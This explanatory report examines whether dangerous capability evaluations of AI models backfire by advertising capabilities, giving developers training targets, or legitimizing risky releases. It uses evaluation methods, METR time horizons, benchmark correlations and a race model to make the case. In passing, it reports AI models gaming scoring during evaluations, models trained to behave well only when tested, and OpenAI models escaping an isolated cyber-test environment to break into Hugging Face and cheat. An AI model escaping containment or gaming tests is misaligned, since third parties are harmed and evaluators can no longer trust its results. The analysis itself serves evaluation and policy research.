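# Whether dangerous capability evaluations can backfire by advertising or legitimizing capabilities

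## What dangerous capability evaluations are, and how they could do harm

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a virus. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests to find out how strong a model's safeguards need to be. Supporters see them as an early warning system. Critics think they can backfire because published results may show rivals and investors what is now possible, developers may start training models to score higher, and testing alone may make a risky release look responsible.

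Much of the vocabulary, and many of the worries, go back to a 2023 paper by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, a group with members at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* separates two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do with that ability. A good result on one does not make up for a bad result on the other, because a model with no tendency to misbehave can still be dangerous if it obeys a criminal. The paper uses "extreme" for harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

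### What evaluators test, and who they are

Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities, including deception, political strategy and self-proliferation (a model breaking out of its environment and paying for its own computing power). Much of today's testing covers four areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomy (carrying out a long task without human help), and AI research. AI research is included because a model that speeds up AI development could bring all the other capabilities sooner.

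*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous only if it removes or weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. An evaluator therefore has to specify who the attacker is and what that attacker still lacks. In one biology study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Both tests address the same threat, and anyone who saw only the first would be considerably more alarmed. Cyber tests resemble the real harm more closely than biology tests do, because real cyberattacks also happen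 on computers.

Developers test their own models, and Shevlane and colleagues think nothing can replace this, because internal staff know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. Outside testers add a degree of independence. METR, a nonprofit research group, focuses on autonomy and AI research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization established in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS wants CAISI to coordinate tests that compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can do with and without a given model. Private security companies such as Irregular also test models.

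### From a threat to a decision

AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, illustrates the steps. The threat is that an attacker, or a model acting on its own, compromises a well-secured company network with no expert guiding each move. Nobody can responsibly test this on real companies, so evaluators build a proxy task, a safer stand-in. AISI used to adapt public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which players hack a small system to find a hidden string. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple for advanced systems, and poor at representing real defenders' monitoring.

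The replacement is the cyber range, a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not plant a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy was still a proxy for a real network. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lack features of well-defended networks, such as active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

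The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators use prompting, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. Without it, a test can badly underestimate a model. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly improved its performance. For Zero Energy, AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's more general routine. Staff choose the software that gives a model its tools, adjust it on a small set of practice tasks, and then launch six runs on each task in a larger, separate test set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. The process takes at least a week or two.

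An evaluation also produces a score. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 completed runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, at 42.6 hours and $429. A misconfiguration gave the models somewhat more initial access than AISI had intended, but the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the team had still expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

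A test that every strong model passes cannot rank the next ones, which is why Shevlane and colleagues recommended a wide spread of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has such a spread. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success on Irregular's FrontierCyber test rose from 14% to 63% on the Easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the Hard ones, while neither model solved an Elite challenge. (Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, so the labels are evidently a rough guide to what a model finds difficult.)

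A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger precautions are due, to those precautions. An evaluation score by itself doesn't commit anyone to anything. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a system's maintainers) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

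The decision about GPT-6 Astra took about four weeks in public view. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. By then it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. OpenAI released the model on September 3, along with its *Safety overview* (2026) and a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, including its evaluation results. OpenAI made this decision on its own evidence, and AISI published the Zero Energy results three months later as support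 for the rating OpenAI had already given.

### Time horizons and held-out tasks

For autonomy the best-known score is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR first times skilled people on its tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

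Here *t* is the human time for a task, *p* is the chance that the model completes it, *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. The 80% horizon, the task length at which *p* is 0.8, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of *h* when *β* is 1.

People often misread the number. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that the model can do every two-hour job, because METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR compares the model with a capable newcomer to a project, who would be slower than someone already familiar with it.

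Any such score loses its meaning if the model has already seen the answers. Evaluators therefore rely on held-out tasks, which they keep private so that nobody can train a model on them. METR (2026) reported that only about 15% of its task suite was public, and recalculated models' horizons without that part. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop was probably not due to a leak, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and the public ones happened to include several optimization problems, a type at which the model was unusually good. OpenAI addressed the same concern after Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, by testing the model again on 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript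 in the Chrome browser.

### The hazards

Shevlane and colleagues listed four hazards of conducting and reporting evaluations. The one they discuss most is that the work may advance or spread the capabilities it is meant to guard against. Results can show that a new offensive technology works, and this news alone may draw money into weapons programs. They recall a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Test datasets are dual use, since other people can train models on them. Elicitation techniques that work on one model may work on similar ones. Evaluators also sometimes deliberately train a dangerous model to study it, which in the more inventive cases resembles gain-of-function research on viruses.

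Sharing results could also add to competitive pressure. Dangerous capabilities tend to rise with general ability, so a developer that sees a rival's results may learn that it is falling behind and cut back on safety work to catch up. The group therefore suggested that developers tell each other only that a model has passed some high threshold, and hold back the details until deployment.

They also warned of superficial improvements to safety. If developers train a model to pass the tests, whether by accident or to fool an auditor, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, a good result no longer indicates low risk. A weaker version of this problem can occur without cheating. Developers who keep discarding models that fail will, over time, favor training methods that produce passing models, including methods that teach a model to behave well only when tested.

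The remaining hazard is harm during the test. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. This was a containment failure, which needs different remedies from the effects of a published score.

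The paper lists overtrust among the limitations of evaluation. People may put too much faith in results and release risky models under a false sense of security. This report counts overtrust as a hazard because it is the core of the complaint that evaluations legitimize dangerous capabilities.

Advertising covers the publication of striking results and the competitive pressure that follows. Legitimizing covers overtrust, which superficial improvements increase by producing good results that mean little. The worry about training targets fits the 2023 list less neatly. Shevlane and colleagues mainly feared that developers would train models to look safe on the tests, while the newer worry is that developers will train models to score high on tests of dangerous ability. The closest item on the list is the warning about datasets. A single document can both advertise and legitimize. The announcements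 about Astra publicized a model's ability to break into hardened systems, and also presented the company as careful and in control.

### Three comparisons, and what would have happened anyway

Debates about backfire often confuse three situations: nobody evaluates the model, somebody evaluates it privately, or somebody evaluates it and publishes the results. A private evaluation changes what the developer knows, and perhaps what a government knows, but it also creates a risk of harm during the test. Even if nothing is published, the company's managers can trust the results too much, and the test can become a training target. Advertising a capability to outsiders, however, requires publication or a leak.

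Suppose, with invented numbers, that private testing prevents ten units of expected harm and that publishing the results adds four. Testing and publishing together would still prevent six units, though private testing would prevent more. A critic who shows that publication adds four units of harm has given a reason to limit publication, but an argument against testing itself would require showing that testing and publishing together cause more harm than they prevent.

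Real cases fall between these situations. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, so the redactions are only weak evidence of how much the details would have helped other developers. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence on the same subject from models already open to the public. Whether an evaluation is private can also depend on timing. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 10–13 and published on December 1, after the launch, so Zero Energy was a private evaluation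 of that model for more than two weeks.

Any claim of backfire also needs an account of what would have happened without the evaluation or its publication. If a rival laboratory stepped up its work on cyber capabilities after December 1, that would not show that AISI was the cause. OpenAI had been describing Astra's abilities since August, and had given GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at its launch. AISI's report added independent confirmation, with running times and costs. Those details might sway a skeptical government or investor, but only their effect beyond that of OpenAI's own statements would count against publication.

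The August 7 notice is a harder case for defenders of openness because it disclosed a model's abilities 27 days before the public could use it. Competitors presumably would have learned much the same from the launch, so any advertising effect is limited to what they did with the extra 27 days. To judge whether testing legitimized the model, we would need to know whether OpenAI would have released it sooner, later or with weaker safeguards if nobody had tested it. Evaluators already make the same kind of comparison when they measure how much risk a model adds to the tools an attacker already has.

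## Whether evaluations give developers something to train toward

Machine learning researchers measure progress with benchmarks, shared tests on which they compare models. A team tries many changes to its model and keeps the ones that raise its benchmark score. This process is called hill-climbing, and the score is the training target. Critics worry that dangerous capability evaluations give developers such targets, because a good test of hacking also measures progress at hacking. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of what AI safety benchmarks measure, describes a benchmark as both an implicit competition that steers research effort and money and a source of diagnostic information for policy. An evaluator who wants only to inform policy may also steer effort and money toward the capability being tested.

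### Four routes from a test to a stronger model

The simplest way an evaluation can give developers something to train toward is through a published score that they want to beat. For this to happen, outsiders need to see results for several models and know roughly what the test covers, but they do not need the tasks. A company that wants its model to have a longer time horizon can build its own long software projects and train on those. Keeping the tasks private does not prevent this. If anything, it makes the target more effective, because a developer who cannot see the tasks has to make the model more capable to score higher.

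The time horizon is a crude target, though. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, wrote in a note METR published in January 2026 that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. An engineer choosing between two versions of a model would learn almost nothing from such a number, but a company could still want it for an announcement.

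A developer can also train on the test's own tasks, preferably with answers, or on imitations, which a description may be enough to make. In the suite that METR used in 2025, only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were then advancing, so one or two extra successes there would have noticeably lengthened the measured time horizon. METR had published a description of every task in the larger collection that supplied most of those 14, and many were hacking puzzles or machine learning problems. A developer could have paid a data company to write hundreds like them.

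The effect of training toward an evaluation depends on whether the developer uses the evaluation's own tasks or similar ones. A model that has memorized the answers scores higher without becoming more dangerous, which causes a false alarm and may lead people to ignore later alarms. A model that has practiced on hundreds of similar hacking puzzles may have become better at hacking. Checks for leaked answers would detect memorization but not this kind of practice.

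There is little public evidence that developers have done either with dangerous capability tests. Their precautions are better documented. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on METR's tasks, though an outside evaluator who cannot inspect the training data has to take such an assurance largely on trust. OpenAI retested Astra on newly disclosed flaws after its perfect ExploitBench score.

In the best-known comparable case, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished math problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. The following month, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train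 on them. Epoch had kept back a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

The episode did not show that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer who holds the problems can gain from them without training on them, for example by trying several training methods and keeping whichever scores best. Mathematical skill is not a dangerous capability in the usual sense, but developers who run their own hacking and biology tests are in the same position, since they hold the tasks, the answers and the model.

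Developers can also use automatically graded tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader marks each attempt, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. A well-built evaluation already includes the grader, such as software that checks whether a model reached the last machine in a cyber range or whether an exploit ran. In a note for METR, Kwa points out that anything a computer can grade can serve as a training environment, and that companies already train heavily on such environments. Kwa raised this as a concern about accuracy, because gradable tests will tend to overstate how well models do real work unless evaluators can build more realistic tasks than the companies' own, which is hard.

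The same observation limits the backfire worry, because a few more puzzles will not help companies much if they already have better environments than evaluators do. An unusually realistic test would be worth more. AISI, for example, needed five months and an outside security firm to build Zero Energy. A rival could train on such a test only if its software and grader became public, because a score or written description would not be enough. But if a developer's own evaluation team built the test, its staff could train on it without publication, and only an internal rule would keep it out of training.

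Training toward a badly graded test may not produce the skill that the test is supposed to measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognize unsafe behavior in records of what AI agents did. Answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.690 on the test's main measure. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A developer who trained toward a high score could therefore end up with a model that is useless for detecting unsafe behavior. A badly graded test of a dangerous skill would be a poor training target for the same reason, which offers some reassurance, but evaluators are trying to fix such flaws in their tests.

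The remaining way an evaluation could help developers is through elicitation, since others can copy the methods an evaluator uses to draw out a capability. This requires the method to be public in enough detail to reproduce, even if the score and the tasks stay secret. Step-by-step prompting greatly improved GPT-3's results, which shows how much a discovery that takes few resources can help.

More recent gains look smaller. METR's early work on its scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, reportedly improved performance less than waiting six months for a better-trained model would have. According to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR compared its scaffolds with Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding products, and found no significant difference. If that is right, a leading company would gain almost nothing by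 copying METR's scaffolds. A small group using a downloadable model might gain more, because it has no product team to improve its tools.

### The dispute over METR's time horizon

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, raised the worry about public scores with METR in an online discussion. Wyeth found the time horizon very helpful for thinking about how soon powerful AI might arrive, but said it seemed to be about the last benchmark AI companies should optimize, because it rewards models for acting independently over long periods on tasks relevant to AI systems improving AI systems. Wyeth accepted that companies could run similar tests internally, but thought that making this number a prominent way to compare different companies' models added to the risk.

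A METR researcher, speaking only personally, replied that some hype was hard to avoid but that the project was still highly net positive. The researcher argued that companies already believe in automated AI research and explicitly aim for it, but the public does not know this, so the public learns more from the chart than the companies do. METR can also bring the chart to policymakers and to companies writing safety frameworks.

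The companies' own statements support the premise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck described GPT-5 as foreshadowing a "recursive self-improvement loop", in which one model helps make training data for the next. Both statements came after METR published the chart in March 2025, so strictly they cannot show what the companies would have wanted without it. Better evidence is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent that improves algorithms, including those used to train AI models. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2025, and two months is very little time to conceive and build such a system in response to a chart.

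The METR researcher also said that if the chart's main effect were to speed up the automation of AI research, companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic. Business customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked or public company plans would set targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

Naming signs like these in advance is good practice, but they would catch only a large effect. A chart could speed up research by a few percent without producing any of them. Most would also be hard for an outsider to see, since METR knows who asks it for advice and sales teams know why customers sign. The researcher also argued that agents had misbehaved somewhat less than expected, so a little extra progress was unlikely to cross a danger threshold soon. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models weakens that argument.

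An employee of a frontier AI company said in the discussion that outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks. The companies now have hundreds of millions of users, and an ordinary user choosing a provider does not know or care about benchmark results. The employee said the company had reasons to care about long tasks, and AI research tasks in particular, that were unrelated to METR's benchmark.

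This account comes from one person, who has an interest in making the company look unmoved by leaderboards. Investors have also cited the chart, so ordinary users are not its only audience. Still, the reply fits what the METR researcher said about motive. Wyeth is still right that companies are pursuing the ability the chart measures, but the reply weakens the claim that they are pursuing it because of the chart.

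*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who contributed a task to METR's suite and now regrets that kind of work, makes a version of the objection that this reply does not answer. It compares the chart to Moore's law, the semiconductor industry's expectation that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Gordon Moore, the chip company founder it is named after, called it a self-fulfilling prophecy in 2000, because every company invested enough to keep up with the curve for fear of falling behind. On this view, the chart can fulfill itself if companies merely believe that their rivals will double their models' horizons on schedule, even if no company trains on METR's tasks or wants a higher score. The essayist also thinks that companies do aim at the score, but offers no evidence for it.

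The METR researcher had anticipated the comparison with Moore's law, arguing that chipmakers could use it to plan the next generation of manufacturing, whereas a time horizon is much harder to plan. A commenter on the essay added that the chart cannot have influenced the models released before it, which already followed the trend, and that ability grows with computing power whether or not anyone believes in a curve. The point about earlier models is sound and shows that the original trend did not depend on the chart. The point about computing power is weaker, because companies decide how much of it to buy partly based on what they expect to gain from it.

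After publication, progress was faster than the long-run trend. In its January note, METR estimates growth of about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months, compared with every six to seven months in the long-run trend. A self-fulfilling chart would produce this pattern, but so would more computing power and better reinforcement learning, and the timing alone doesn't show which was responsible. The evidence so far makes it hard to believe that the chart gave companies a new goal, but it may have made them somewhat more confident in pursuing one they already had.

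### Which scores a developer would want to raise

An evaluation gives developers something to train toward only if they want to score well on it. Whether they do became the central issue in an online discussion about Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level academic questions. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, had concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong (Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later put the error rate at 18%). When someone suggested that more people should review benchmarks this way, a commenter objected that benchmarks have been a core method of increasing AI capabilities for more than a decade. The commenter argued that safety researchers who improve benchmarks are at best distracted and should leave the job to people who already work on capabilities.

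Another participant replied that decision-makers benefit greatly from knowing how close AI is to enabling bioterrorism, cybercrime or automated research. They did not expect AI researchers to optimize models for bioterrorism or cybercrime, but found automated research "much dicier". The critic accepted part of this, but said that a dishonest company might optimize for harmful skills, and that even fairly honest ones would optimize for chemistry and biology questions that are not specific to misuse. The two eventually more or less agreed that tests of purely malicious skills are safer to build than a general science exam, and that private tests are a reasonable compromise.

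The argument is strong for biological weapons. No company can advertise that its model gives better instructions for spreading a pathogen, because doing so would attract the police. But many biology evaluations test skills less directly tied to weapons, such as planning an experiment or working out why a laboratory protocol failed, and drug companies would pay for those skills. Developers therefore have more reason to train toward a test when its questions are less specific to misuse. Evaluators have good reasons to avoid very specific questions, which are hazardous to write down.

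The argument can fail in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, and defenders often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Defenders are paying customers, and OpenAI has named a model for this work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. A high score on an exploit test that warns a government of danger now also gives a bank's security team a reason to use the model. A developer can deliberately raise that score for legitimate commercial reasons, without anyone in the company wishing to help criminals. The participant who grouped cybercrime with bioterrorism was right about crime as a goal, but the skill used in cybercrime also has a large legal market.

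Cyber tests are also the easiest to turn into training environments, because software can grade them. Much of AI research also has strong commercial appeal, and a computer can often check the results, such as whether a program runs faster. Wet-lab experiments take days, and software can't grade them. The risk of creating a training target is therefore greatest for cyber and AI research, and smallest for tests specific to biological and chemical weapons. A general rule for or against publishing dangerous capability tests would be wrong for at least one of these areas.

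### Whether the tests measure anything separate from general ability

All of this assumes that a dangerous capability test gives developers a distinct target. If its score rises whenever a model becomes more capable in general, developers will raise it even without training toward it. Ren and colleagues devised a way to check whether benchmark scores track general capability and applied it to dozens of safety benchmarks.

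They began by collecting the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, including mathematics problems, common-sense questions and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. These scores form a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would dominate because of its units. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Writing those weights as the vector PC₁, model *i* has the capability score

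$$c_i = (B \cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i$$

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The next step was to compare the capability scores with each safety benchmark, which they first flipped where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models. With *n* models and no ties, it is

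$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *dᵢ* is the difference between a model's rank on one measure and its rank on the other. Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1. Ren and colleagues write these values as percentages and treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 67.5% with one another. They repeated the exercise with the amount of computation used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it.

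They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that could contribute to an attack but don't include instructions for one. The table also gives results for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and for a test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to get around a model's refusals.

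| Test | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| WMDP chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |
| GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |

The WMDP figures are negative only because the scale is flipped, so that more correct answers give a model a lower safety score. The generally stronger models almost always answered more of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly. Ren and colleagues concluded that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since a company that just trains a bigger model will see its safety score fall. They also noted that the flipped scale gives developers a useful target, because they can improve their score by removing hazardous knowledge from a model. But they dismissed GPQA as adding little beyond general ability because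 of a 77.7% correlation, and WMDP adds even less by that standard.

If dangerous capability scores in general behaved like this, there would be much less reason to worry that they give developers a training target. A developer that wanted a higher WMDP score would train a stronger model, which it was going to do anyway. The test would also be less informative, because anyone could predict the ranking from MMLU or the size of the training run. The test would still be needed to measure levels, which Spearman's correlation ignores. Three models scoring 20, 30 and 40 give the same correlation as three scoring 70, 80 and 90, but applying a safety framework requires knowing which side of a threshold a model is on.

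The 2024 result does not justify going that far, because its models ranged from tiny to large, and nearly any test of knowledge would put such different models in a similar order. The pattern may not hold among models of roughly equal strength. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) tested four leading models of the time on WMDP's chemistry questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o reached 70–75% accuracy, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were close competitors, so general ability is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Results from four models are not enough to tell whether training data, refusals or something else explains it.

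The correlation also comes from models whose developers were mostly not trying to raise WMDP scores, so we can't infer from it what would happen if one of them tried. A developer might be able to raise the WMDP score alone, just as a person can gain weight without growing taller even though height and weight are correlated in the population.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that tests of supposedly different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly with each other as tests of the same ability did. This supports the view that much of what developers treat as separate abilities is one general ability. However, benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The study left out tasks that needed more than one exchange with the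 model, so its results do not cover hacking a network or carrying out a research project.

Wang and colleagues did test up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 as agents. Their safety tests measured behavior, such as whether an agent carries out a harmful request, rather than dangerous ability. Scores on MMLU and GPQA together had a correlation of 0.60 with success at multi-step customer service tasks. Knowledge thus only moderately predicts performance as an agent, which is what current cyber and autonomy evaluations test.

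They also showed how unstable these correlations can be. On R-Judge, scores for recognizing harmless records as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20. Other measures from the same test remained strongly correlated with MMLU, at 0.71 and 0.76. An analyst could therefore conclude that R-Judge is or isn't a capability test, depending on which measure they used.

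Agents' abilities also differ widely by subject. METR found similar time horizons in software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. A single general ability would not alone explain such gaps, and developers' choices about what to train on are one likely cause. The redundancy that Ren and colleagues found is therefore most convincing for multiple-choice tests of knowledge, where giving developers a training target would do little extra harm. It is much less reassuring about long, automatically graded hacking and research tasks, which developers have commercial reasons to train models on and can turn into training environments.

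## What published results tell rival developers

A published evaluation can change what a rival company does even if nobody there trains toward the test. OpenAI's competitors could learn from the Zero Energy results that an AI model can take over a hardened company network unaided, that OpenAI had such a model, and that a typical run cost only $168. Because the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved the range, a competitor with a model about as good as Sol could also estimate how far behind it was. A company that doubted a model could do this may now try to build one that can. A company that learns it is slightly behind may skip safety work to catch up, while one that learns it is far behind may decide not to compete.

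### Learning that something is possible

A company that starts a research project is gambling, and a rival's success improves the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $100 million and would be worth $250 million if it worked. It is worth starting only if the chance of success is above 40%. A company that puts the chance at 30% stays out. Then a rival succeeds, the company raises its estimate to 80%, and it begins. It has received no instructions and still has to do all the work. (Coming second may also shrink the prize, which pulls the other way.)

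Economists have studied this effect in races between firms. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model by Choi, in which a race has two stages and nobody knows how hard the first one is. One firm's early success always helps its opponent, because it suggests that the stage is easier than feared. In the 2016 paper's own model, firms choose whether to announce a success, and they do so only before a certain point near the start of the race. If AI companies behaved this way, outside evaluators would reveal the most late in the race, when companies would rather say nothing. So far, though, AI companies have had a strong reason to announce their successes, because they sell the resulting products.

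The most direct evidence from AI concerns GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of nine such models by the research organization Rethink Priorities, ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that most accelerated the development of similar models. Sponsored computing power and free training software came next. DeepMind and Google apparently lagged mainly because they had not realized how useful these models were, or how predictably they would improve with size. Across all the cases, the main obstacle was access to computing power. Publicity does not supply that, so the news probably mattered most to rivals who already had the means to act on it.

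That ranking is one researcher's judgment from a few cases, and the publicity was about a generally useful model rather than a test of dangerous abilities. Leading developers are also already convinced that bigger models are better. A result like Zero Energy can still surprise them about a particular skill or its price, but it is unlikely to change a company's direction as GPT-3 did. Anthropic seems to worry more about details than headlines, judging by what it redacted from METR's report on its research.

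### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) makes the best-known argument that developers are safer knowing less about each other. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

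Cutting corners often changes who wins when *μ* is small, but rarely when *μ* is large, because teams then differ widely in ability. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, so the lower safety also reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

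If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the strong can afford precautions and the weak gamble. If every capability is public, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. The second team could overtake a leader with safety *s* by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal at *s* = *Δ*/*e*, the highest safety level the leader can choose without inviting a challenge. The three equilibrium safety levels are

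$$s_{\text{none}}=\min\Big(1,\frac{\mu}{en}\Big),\qquad s_{\text{private}}=\min\Big(1,\frac{x}{en-e+1}\Big),\qquad s_{\text{public}}=\min\Big(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\Big)$$

Two examples, each with two teams, show how much the answer can vary.

| What the teams know | Disaster risk, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 | Disaster risk, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
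| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the first example, *μ* equals *en*, so uninformed teams choose complete safety. A team that knows its own capability chooses *s* = *x*/2. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 2*μ*/3, here 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. For public information, averaging over all possible gaps gives, when *μ* is at least *e*,

$$\text{risk}=1-\frac{\mu}{3e}+\frac{(\mu-e)^3}{3e\mu^2}$$

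which comes to 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. About a quarter of the time the gap is larger than 1 and the leader takes every precaution, but close races more than cancel this out.

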